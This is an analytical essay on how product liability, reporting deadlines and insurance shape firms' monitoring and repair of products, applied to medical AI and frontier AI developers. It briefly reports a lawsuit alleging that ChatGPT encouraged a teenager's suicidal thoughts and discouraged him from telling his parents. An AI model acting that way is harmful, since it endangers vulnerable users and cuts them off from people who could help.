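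Reporting duties can make finding a flaw more burdensome for a firm. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products sold in the EU have had to report exploited security flaws within 24 hours of becoming aware of them and submit a fuller report within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The rule stops a firm from hiding a flaw it has found, but because the deadlines run from when the firm becomes aware, a firm that does not look for flaws has nothing to report.

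Prompt repair may spare a US developer punitive damages. But neither US product liability law nor the directive reduces the compensation a developer owes for past injuries in return for finding the fault itself. Ben-Shahar proposed such a reduction for recalls.

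## Studies of how firms respond to liability

Liability can change how much a firm spends on safety before release, how well it monitors and repairs a product afterwards, and whether it sells the product at all. Economists have good data on inventions and market exits because outsiders can observe them. There is less evidence on monitoring and repair, which mostly happen inside the firm.

### Suppliers that left the implant market

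In the 1980s a company called Vitek was the leading US maker of jaw joint implants, each of which contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemicals company DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then turned to DuPont, which had the money to pay damages. According to Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses filed 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40m, roughly what it would have received for the material in 800 million implants.

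DuPont stopped selling material for all permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the suppliers that kept selling required customers to promise to cover any claims and to prove that they had the insurance and assets to do so.

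Galasso and Luo measured how the lawsuits over failed jaw and breast implants affected inventors of other implants, such as heart valves and replacement joints. They took 46,645 US medical device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995, left out jaw and breast implants, and compared technical categories made up mostly of implants with other device categories. From 1990 on, the average implant category produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than it would have if it had kept pace with the others, a fall of 36%. The gap opened in 1990 and reached about 0.9 patents a year by 1995.

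Galasso and Luo found that implant patents by US firms fell relative to those of foreign firms, which sold to the same doctors but could buy materials more easily from suppliers outside the United States. This is good evidence that the loss of suppliers mattered, because a loss of confidence in implants among doctors and patients would have affected both groups. Congress exempted material suppliers from most liability claims over implants in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

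The study therefore measures invention before release and suppliers' exit from a market. It contains no data on whether implant makers monitored devices already in patients more closely. It also does not establish that society lost overall, because Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1bn a year but do not subtract the injuries those devices might have caused.

They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because large suppliers of general-purpose inputs sell to small firms that often could not pay a damages award. A company that licenses a general AI model to medical start-ups is in DuPont's position if those start-ups bring in a tiny part of its revenue. It could forbid medical use, and then even a start-up that monitored its product carefully would lose its supplier. But DuPont could do nothing about a polymer once a surgeon had implanted it,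 while a developer that hosts its own model can still reduce its risk without leaving the medical market.

Other research suggests that liability can encourage invention. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, who found that large US manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. This is only a correlation, and firms that develop riskier products may need more of both insurance and research. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo compared states that had limited doctors' malpractice liability with states that had not. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti 2016) reports that medical device patents were 14% lower in states with limits, and that the effect was strongest in specialties with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics. A doctor who is less likely to be sued has less reason to buy a device that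 prevents injuries. By the same logic, hospitals that are liable for AI errors may demand safer AI, even if the developer is never sued.

### Safer scanners after a scandal

In October 2009 the FDA warned hospitals that a medical centre in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had changed the settings on a CT scanner a year earlier and had not noticed the error. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years, and Congress held a hearing. The FDA eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, but concluded that the manufacturers had broken no rules.

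Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, studied what manufacturers invented after the radiation scandal. They compared patents from 2005 to 2015 in eight categories for limiting radiation with patents in 132 categories for other features of the same kinds of machine. From 2010, each safety category gained an average of 1.78 patents a year relative to the others, on top of the about 1.63 it would have had without the scandal, so the number roughly doubled.

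Some of that increase may have come from firms moving engineers off other features, which would reduce patenting in the comparison group. When Galasso and Luo compared against more distant groups, such as MRI scanners or implants, the increase ranged from 36% to 87%. They also found about 30% more applications to the FDA for new radiation-imaging products than the trend in other devices would predict, though this estimate is less certain. The gap in patents became statistically clear only in 2013, more than three years after the first news stories.

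Liability rules did not change during this period. Publicity made patients and hospitals more worried about radiation, and hospitals replaced or upgraded their CT scanners sooner, so manufacturers could earn money from safer ones. Fear of lawsuits may have been one reason hospitals did this, but the study cannot separate its effect from those of the other reasons.

The new features included alerts that help a hospital catch a wrong dose during use. Galasso and Luo counted these monitoring tools as inventions in new products. A hospital with an old scanner would get them only through an upgrade. The data do not show whether manufacturers repaired scanners already in hospitals, or whether any began to collect dose records that would have revealed the Los Angeles error sooner.

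### Reports that arrive late

Manufacturers generally have 30 days from learning of an adverse event to report it to FDA. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) checked whether they met that deadline in 4,432,548 reports that FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. It compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date FDA received the report. The counts below come from BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

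| When the report reached FDA | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Among reports with a usable date, 16% were late, and two thirds of those were more than five months overdue. The late reports include 1,004 deaths. The commonly cited figure of almost a third counts undated reports as late.

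Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Infusion pumps and glucose monitors were among the devices with many late reports. Late reporting on this scale therefore looks more like the practice of a few firms than of the whole industry. Everhart and colleagues could not tell why firms reported late, and they relied on dates that the manufacturers supplied.

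Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those for high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. Liability protection is one possible explanation, because FDA's full approval shields most high-risk devices from many state claims, and firms with less to fear from lawsuits might take less care over their reports. But high-risk devices also differ in who makes them and how their faults are discovered, and a few devices with very many late reports could account for the whole gap.

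Unlike the patent studies, this study measures safety work after release, but only one step of it. The deadline, like the EU's deadlines for security flaws, runs only from when the manufacturer learns of an event, so a firm that never looks for faults can still meet it every time.

### Carmakers that hid defects

In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars because a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine and keep the airbags from opening. Investigators linked the fault to 124 deaths. GM had known of it as early as 2004, and the repair cost 57 cents a car. The company paid $900m to settle a criminal charge and set aside $625m for victims, a total of nearly $590 a car. Toyota paid $1.2bn in a similar case over cars that accelerated by themselves. Both firms could have avoided most of these costs by acting early, so they presumably expected to go unpunished.

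*Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) uses a mathematical model to explain cover-ups by what regulators tell the public. It doesn't measure how often carmakers hide defects. The US regulator announces every investigation it opens, while the British regulator keeps an investigation confidential until it has concluded that a defect exists. In the model, a carmaker receives a sign that a car may be defective and decides whether to report it. If it stays silent, drivers' complaints may still lead the regulator to investigate, and the regulator may then discover the cover-up and fine the firm.

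With the model's Toyota figures, the expected harm is $125 a car and a recall costs $250 a car. The regulator has a one-in-four chance of investigating without a report, and drivers recover a fifth of the harm if it never investigates. Under these assumptions, a public investigation costs the carmaker $12.50 in lost sales for every $1,000 it would otherwise earn from the car. Even if the defect certainly exists, reporting it saves only about $8.60 in later recall costs, compensation, fines and lost sales, so the carmaker hides it. If the investigation is confidential, reporting loses no sales and saves $3.75, so the carmaker reports the defect.

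Under the same equations, raising the share of harm that drivers recover without an investigation from 20% to 29% would lead the carmaker to report a certain defect even with a public investigation. Raising the chance that a later investigation exposes the cover-up from 20% to 41% would have the same effect. These thresholds depend on the assumed figures, but they suggest that compensation for injuries nobody has officially investigated can matter as much as catching the firm.

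Cho and colleagues find that public announcements do more good than confidential investigations only for very serious defects that probably exist and are expensive to recall. They suggest keeping an investigation confidential when the possible harm is large, or announcing only the second, more thorough phase. The drawback is that people would keep buying and driving the car while the investigation was confidential. They note that the best-known cover-ups came to light in the United States and not in Britain. That fits their model, but the same pattern would appear if US prosecutors looked harder.

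Studies of recalls are more directly relevant to repair after release. Cho and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Colak and Bray, which found that carmakers start recalls more to avoid customer complaints than to avoid a government order. They also cite a 2011 study by Hora and others, which found that firms took longer to recall products for design flaws than for manufacturing defects, and longer for preventive recalls than for reactive ones. Most faults in an AI system resemble design flaws, because every copy has them.

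### Publicity and security patches

Software licences usually disclaim liability for faults, so how quickly vendors fix security flaws shows the effect of other pressures. A 2010 study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tracked how long vendors took to release patches and found that public disclosure of a flaw made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any day, disclosure would raise it to about 5% and shorten the average wait from 50 days to 20. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster.

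The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the same research group's records of flaws from 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The plot does not account for differences between flaws or vendors, so it does not refute the 2010 result. Vendors also often received private notice from CERT, a coordinating centre at Carnegie Mellon University, whose policy was to publish a flaw after 45 days whether or not a patch existed. These vendors already faced the threat of publicity, so comparing them with vendors whose flaws were public from the start would understate the effect of that threat.

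Vendors also seem to patch faster under legislative pressure. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues found this in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, which combined a national database of flaws with vendors' own announcements.

These studies measure repair after release directly, but security flaws are an unusual kind of fault. Once a flaw is public, attackers can use it, and customers see the damage quickly. Attackers don't exploit a sepsis predictor's declining accuracy, so announcing the decline would put less urgent pressure on the developer. A quick patch may also fix a flaw only superficially.

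| Subject of the study | Pressure on the firm | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Implants (Galasso and Luo) | Suppliers' fear of lawsuits | Invention before release; leaving the market |
| Malpractice limits (Crotti) | Lower liability for doctors | Invention before release |
| Radiation scanners (Galasso and Luo) | Publicity | Invention before release |
| Device reports (Everhart and colleagues) | A reporting deadline that applied throughout | Reporting after release |
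| Security patches (Arora and others) | Publicity | Repair after release |

None of these studies measures how a change in liability affects monitoring or repair. The EU's new product liability directive could provide a test, because Germany has passed its national law and Austria is late in passing its own. A researcher could compare how quickly developers fix faults in the two countries. But a developer that runs one system in both countries will repair it for both, so the comparison might find no difference even if the German law had changed the developer's behaviour.

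### The chatbot lawsuits

For general AI systems, the closest thing to evidence is a series of lawsuits over harm to young chatbot users. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents, and it claims wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

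Both companies announced safeguards on the day of the suit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI published a post on improvements it hoped to make, such as better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. In its November answer to the complaint, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced parental controls and formed an expert council, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*.

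| Date | Lawsuits | Safeguards | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | The company describes a helpline pop-up and plans tighter content limits for minors | National press coverage |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue the same company | A separate model for users under 18 | The Texas attorney general opens an investigation |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI lists planned safeguards | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children |
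| September 2025 | Both cases continue | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry; a Senate panel hears from both families |
| October 2025 | Both cases continue | Character Technologies announces an end to open-ended chat for minors | California passes a law on companion chatbots; senators propose banning them for minors |

The order of events is consistent with lawsuits having produced the safeguards, but doesn't prove that they did. Safeguards take time to design, so work on those a company announced alongside a lawsuit had probably begun before the suit. The suit may have affected only the date of the announcement. The deaths themselves may also have prompted the work, even with no prospect of a claim.

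The later safeguards are just as hard to attribute. Character Technologies announced its restriction on minors five months after a judge let most of Garcia's case proceed, but only 16 days after California's governor signed the new law and one day after senators introduced their bill. Meta comes close to being a useful comparison, a company that faced the same press and politicians but no similar lawsuit. It restricted what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers in August 2025, two weeks after Reuters published Meta's internal rules for them. At the time, no family had brought a prominent suit over a death linked to Meta's chatbots. Meta did face many other lawsuits over teenagers' use of its social networks, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of publicity.

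The safeguards also differ in kind. OpenAI's parental controls changed a released product, while Character Technologies withdrew its main product from one group of users, much as DuPont withdrew from permanent implants. Withdrawal removes the risk on that service, although some teenagers will have moved to other chatbots. It is not publicly known whether either company now tests new models more thoroughly before release, and the dates do not show that either company's safeguards reduced harm.

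No verdict has yet awarded damages for these harms. Character Technologies and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others. OpenAI has denied responsibility in the Raine case, arguing that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to ThePrint. His parents' lawyers use the same chat history, from OpenAI's own records, to argue that the company is responsible.

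The suits against OpenAI have since multiplied. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death cases and put them on hold until a trial judge took over (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*). By July there were about two dozen suits over self-harm and other injuries, and lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, filed three new suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

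These cases may eventually produce better evidence than the dates do, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Those could show when OpenAI's staff first proposed each safeguard, what it would have cost, and whether anyone mentioned the risk of a lawsuit when they decided to go ahead.

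## Insurance as a monitor of developers

Liability insurance can weaken the pressure that lawsuits put on a developer, but it also gives the insurer a financial reason to find out whether the developer looks for faults and repairs them. Scholars disagree about which effect is stronger.

### How insurers counter moral hazard

In the earlier worked example, the system has a 20% chance a year of a fault that does $5m of harm, monitoring costs $0.4m a year, and a $0.3m fix avoids $4m of the harm. If the developer is liable for all the harm, its incentive to monitor depends on its insurance. Without insurance, it gains $0.34m a year from monitoring, after paying for monitoring and any fixes, so it monitors. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it gains nothing from monitoring, or even from fixing a fault that somebody else reports.

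An insurer can restore the incentive by setting premiums according to risk. It expects to pay $1m a year in claims for a developer that doesn't monitor and $0.2m for one that monitors and repairs. If premiums reflect the difference, monitoring saves the developer $0.8m and costs it $0.46m, including the expected cost of fixes. This works only if the insurer can tell which developers monitor and repair. Even then, a developer that has already paid its premium for the year saves nothing by spending $0.3m on a fix, so the insurer has to make the repair a condition of coverage or pay for it.

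A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays first. With a $1m deductible, the developer pays $1m whether a fault does $5m of harm or, after a fix, $1m. This gives it some reason to prevent faults but none to repair them. Making the developer pay a percentage of every loss would give it a reason to repair them, but monitoring would become worthwhile for the developer only at 57.5%, which would leave less than half of each loss insured.

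Insurers can also require safeguards before they sell a policy, inspect the policyholder during the year, and refuse to pay a claim if the policyholder broke the conditions. The threat of refusal is strong, but the insurer can refuse only after the harm has happened, and the injured people may then go unpaid.

Insurers sometimes also pay for safety research. Suppose a new test for drift costs $2m to develop and prevents $50,000 of claims a year per policyholder. An insurer with 100 policyholders recovers the cost in about five months, while one with ten takes four years. Rival insurers can use the test without paying for it, so large or specialised insurers have the most reason to fund such work. US car insurers did so jointly in 1959 when they founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which developed crash ratings. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani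 and Kvist hope that insurers will do the same for AI. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance.

### Why insurance depends on liability

A liability insurer pays only for harm that its policyholder is liable for. If the developer in the example is liable for a fifth of the harm, monitoring and repair cut expected claims by $0.16m a year. The insurer will not offer a discount larger than that, so the discount would not cover the $0.4m cost of monitoring. A developer with no liability faces no claims, so its insurer has no reason to inspect it, even if the law requires the developer to buy a policy.

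In 2025 a working group on frontier AI in California published a draft report that treated insurance as a policy tool. The Institute for Law & AI's response, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), objected that insurance without liability would probably not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. Policies that cover a company's own losses work without liability, but they protect the company, not its patients or customers.

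Insurance does most to encourage monitoring when a developer is liable for more than it could pay. A developer with $1m in assets can lose only $1m, however bad the fault is. If the law requires it to carry $5m of coverage, its insurer bears the whole loss and charges for it in advance. If the premium reflects risk, the developer then receives the full $0.8m saving from monitoring.

### Trout's two questions

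Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out when insurance reduces harm overall. He first asks whether something already distorts a firm's incentives before it buys insurance, because if nothing does, insurance can only add moral hazard. He then asks whether insurers will do enough to reduce harm to outweigh that moral hazard. Trout now works for AIUC, and states that he completed the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it.

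On the first question, Trout expects insurance to help little with small, frequent accidents that hurt a product's own customers, because customers and courts already punish careless firms. He sees more room for improvement in rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general models, race each other for market share, and much of the benefit of their safety research goes to competitors. One company's accident could also damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did to nuclear power, so each has an incentive to leave paying for prevention to the others. Trout adds that young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect unlikely dangers.

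He doesn't think lack of assets is the main problem for the largest developers. A company seems able to buy at most about $20bn of coverage in total, which adds little to what the largest developers could already pay. Insurance would do more for smaller developers.

Medical AI falls between Trout's two groups. A fault in a sepsis predictor is a product accident, but it harms patients rather than the hospital that chose the product.

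Trout answers the second question by looking at the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. Insurers inspect large corporate customers more closely than small ones, because an inspection costs little relative to a large policy. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100m get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. A start-up with a tool in 20 hospitals would probably get a standard policy and a questionnaire.

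The type of risk also affects how much effort insurers put into assessing it. When a risk is new, they usually sell small policies and set prices from the claims that follow. They model the risk in advance only if a single loss could be ruinous. If harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, insurers raise premiums too late to change the behaviour that caused it.

Trout finds that specialist insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) have the best record. A mutual's owners gain directly when losses fall, and they know enough about each other's work to spot carelessness.

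Competition can discourage insurers from paying to make customers safer, because those customers may then switch to a cheaper rival. A monopoly insurer avoids this problem. But under negligence law, courts often judge a firm's care against its industry's usual practice, so a single insurer covering a whole industry could keep claims down by keeping that standard low. Strict liability removes this incentive, which is one reason Trout prefers it.

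### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, has existed since the late 1990s. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it largely failed to make policyholders safer. They expect AI insurance to fail in the same way, except for visible accidents such as car crashes.

Their first reason is that insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Companies did not have to report most incidents, and kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

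Insurers also struggled to judge how careful a customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires, which miss technical details such as how a company has set up multi-factor authentication (a login that requires a second proof of identity). Customers and brokers resist closer inspection, and an insurer that insists on it can lose business. Premiums therefore depend mostly on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improves its security pays much the same as before.

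After an attack, insurers often supply lawyers to oversee the investigation. The most serious charge against insurers is that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because claimants could use the record in court. As a result, even the insurers' own claims files don't always show which safeguards worked. In the worked example, if injured people recover 70% of the harm from an unmonitored fault, legal tactics that cut this to 50% save the insurer $0.2m a year without preventing any harm. Paying for monitoring and repairs instead would save it $0.56m in claims at a cost of $0.46m, a net gain of $0.1m. The insurer therefore gains more from the legal tactics if the lawyers cost less than $0.1m a year.

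Trout (2026) accepts that this happens in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, and thinks that only clearer liability and disclosure laws can stop it. But he argues that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan policyholders' systems continuously, partly with data from cloud companies, and have agreed on some controls to require, including multi-factor authentication. He adds that even a crude premium rises with the scale of a company's activity and so discourages excessive risk. Such a premium may slow reckless expansion, but if it ignores precautions, it doesn't encourage developers to monitor products already on the market.

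It is much harder to show that insurers' requirements reduced losses. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. That is evidence about adoption rather than losses, and companies had other reasons to adopt the technology.

Trout points out that cyber insurers' loss ratio, claims as a share of premiums, was only 32.4% in 2017, the year of two huge attacks, and that it returned to its earlier level after a jump during the pandemic. But the ratio can fall without any drop in claims. If an insurer with $60m of claims and $100m of premiums triples its premiums, its ratio falls from 60% to 20%. Insurers also exclude many catastrophic losses from coverage, so the ratio omits them. The ratios show that cyber insurance is profitable, and Trout uses them only to judge how well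 insurers price the market as a whole.

The evidence from other kinds of insurance is better, but mixed. Trout cites a US study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them, in return for a possible discount, became 30% safer. A 2004 study he also cites found strong evidence that the spread of car insurance made drivers less careful. Pollution insurance seems to reduce large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but in some cases it is associated with more small, frequent accidents.

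### Nuclear power

US utilities refused to build nuclear plants until they could buy insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry it, made clear who was liable, and provided federal money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers then pooled their capital in a joint company, American Nuclear Insurers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly, and adds a surcharge to the premium if an inspection goes badly. Its ratings of the plants correlate with the federal regulator's reports.

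The insurers also judged the risk well despite having almost no accident data. According to a 1981 study that Trout cites, their premiums implied one serious reactor accident every 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report from 1975 had estimated one every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer than the report's.

American Nuclear Insurers already covered the nuclear industry in 1979, but inspections did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident that year. After the accident, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and issues report cards. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells only to members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute once got two top executives at a plant's owner removed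 by passing damaging information to the regulator.

Serious safety incidents at US plants have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But a strong federal regulator was inspecting the same plants throughout, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the insurers and the institute.

Nuclear power is also easier to insure than general AI models. About a hundred reactors stand at known sites under one regulator, and an accident happens in one place. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this with a general AI model, where one defect could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies at once. Insurers depend on most customers not having large losses in the same year. But only a few companies build such models, so an insurer would have fewer firms to inspect than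 in nuclear power.

### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Most businesses' existing policies don't mention AI and may cover harm from it by default, which insurers call silent coverage. Insurers have begun to remove this coverage. The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damages. CSIS counts more than 60 groups of insurers that filed such requests. Most used standard exclusions for generative AI that became available in January. The firm that drafts the standard forms confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

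Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked whether their policies had one, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

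The insurer W.R. Berkley filed the broadest wording, which excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could lose its coverage because a claimant's lawyer mentioned AI, even if AI played no part. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new clauses cover.

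Excluding AI from an insurance policy can make a developer more careful. Suppose courts make the developer in the worked example pay 60% of the harm, and it has the money to do so. Under an old policy with a flat premium and silent coverage, the developer gains nothing from monitoring. Once the insurer excludes AI, monitoring is worth $0.42m a year to the developer, slightly more than it costs. The exclusion sacrifices little oversight, because an insurer that hadn't noticed it was covering AI was not inspecting AI systems.

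For a start-up with $1m in assets, however, the exclusion removes the insurance money that would have compensated injured people, while the start-up still risks no more than $1m. A hospital or other deployer without coverage has more reason to audit its AI tools or stop using them, but it can't repair them, and its contract usually limits what it can recover from the developer.

Wording as broad as Berkley's also does not reward care, because a developer that monitors its product loses coverage along with one that doesn't. It gives claimants who want the insurer to pay a reason to leave AI out of their complaints if they can, which would make AI faults harder to find in court records.

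The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey do not expect a crisis. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will grow, as one did for cyber risk.

### Policies written for AI

That separate market exists but is small. CSIS describes several products.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
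| Munich Re (since 2018) | A model that falls short of an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and customer agree the measure in advance |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false or inaccurate output, breaches of regulation | Up to $25m per customer |
| AIUC | AI products such as those of the voice company ElevenLabs | Up to $50m; certification, with outside tests every quarter |
| Testudo (January 2026) | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI | Aimed at medium and large companies |
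| AXA XL (October 2024) | Tampered training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

Munich Re's policy comes closest to insuring against drift. Suppose it guaranteed that a skin-cancer tool would catch at least 85% of melanomas. The customer could claim only by measuring what share the tool caught, so the policy would give someone a reason to collect the usually missing labels. But if the developer held the policy, it would lose less when its product got worse, so the insurer would have to charge more for a neglected product, or stop covering it, at the next renewal.

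AIUC's quarterly tests are the most explicit requirement for safety work after release. To get coverage, vendors must meet its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and an outside evaluator checks that they comply. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that vendors accept this because large customers want proof of insurance. If so, the incentive comes from sales as well as from the premium, but the sales incentive lasts only as long as those customers keep asking for proof.

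The law firm Browne Jacobson's *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance* suggests that monitoring data may replace the loss history that insurers lack for AI. Insurers could ask for records of errors and drift, logs of what the system did, and controls on updates, and could refuse coverage or pay less to companies that had none of these. The firm warns that these records would also start new disputes. An insurer might refuse a claim because the logs had gaps, or because they showed that the company knew of the problem. A developer that expects such refusals has the same reason to avoid putting findings in writing as one that fears claimants.

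*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers use performance tests directly in pricing. AIUC staff led the work, with co-authors including insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper argues that past claims will always lag behind what AI agents can do, because the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every four months. Insurers can test an AI agent cheaply before it does any harm, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor.

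The same group recommends that insurers exclude losses they can't yet bear, such as losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce thousands of claims. The exclusion protects insurers, but an insurer that doesn't pay for a supplier's faults has no reason to press the supplier to fix them.

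### How frontier developers insure themselves

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300m of coverage for emerging AI risks, and CSIS still relied on that figure in 2026. Anthropic is using its own money to pay a single copyright settlement of $1.5bn, five times that amount. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that insurers don't yet have enough capital to cover the companies that provide frontier models.

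Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, an insurance company owned by its only customer. Google, Meta and Microsoft already use captives for some risks. A captive lets a company set money aside for claims and pass some of the risk to outside reinsurers, which insure insurers. But the parent still bears most of the loss and controls the insurer that is supposed to monitor it, so a captive provides little outside oversight.

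The largest developers therefore bear most of the cost of their own lawsuits. Insurance creates little moral hazard for them, but no insurer has enough at stake to spend much on monitoring them.

Silent coverage may not help developers either. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims that it had negligently designed its social networks to be addictive.

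### Proposals for compulsory insurance

Trout proposes requiring only the few frontier developers to insure against a short list of catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure. Each would need at least about $2bn of coverage from an insurer with a strong financial rating, and could not use an insurer it owns (a "captive").

He contrasts this with a broad mandate that covers thousands of companies for everyday harms, up to limits of about $100m. Insurers would compete for those customers on price and wait for claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and the largest developers would use captives (insurers they own).

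No insurer now sells the coverage Trout wants to require. He estimates from conversations with insurers that a policy of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of its limit each year, or $18m to $30m for $300m of coverage. Cyber policies usually cost less than 0.5% of their limit. He expects insurers to refuse coverage much above $500m. He proposes that developers form a mutual and insure each other, as nuclear operators did. The mutual could borrow engineers from the developers, and its members would have a say in how carefully their rivals behave. If developers failed to form one, the government could force insurers to create a joint company, but premiums would be higher.

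Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues for compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to licensed private auditors. A bill before the US House would make the largest developers hire such auditors. Weil compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had reason to be lenient because the companies they rated could take their business elsewhere. An insurer that is too lenient, by contrast, has to pay the resulting claims.

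Weil's policies would run for a year and cover a developer's whole business. The insurer would reassess the risk for a new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights, but the existing policy would cover ordinary updates. Drift happens without a decision by the developer, so it would not trigger a reassessment, and the insurer would notice it only through regular monitoring.

Trout and Weil disagree about how well insurance works for rare disasters. Trout thinks insurers are most effective there, because one claim can threaten their survival. Weil thinks such disasters will hardly affect the premium, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit or at bankruptcy. Suppose a catastrophe that does $100bn of harm has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. Society should be willing to pay up to $100m a year to prevent it. An insurer with a $2bn policy expects to lose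 only $2m a year, so it would spend at most $2m a year on prevention. Trout's argument therefore holds for losses near the policy limit, but Weil's applies when losses are far above it.

Weil would therefore add other tools, such as making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes. He also expects that insurers would demand tighter security and closer monitoring to prevent ordinary losses, and that these measures would reduce extreme risks too.

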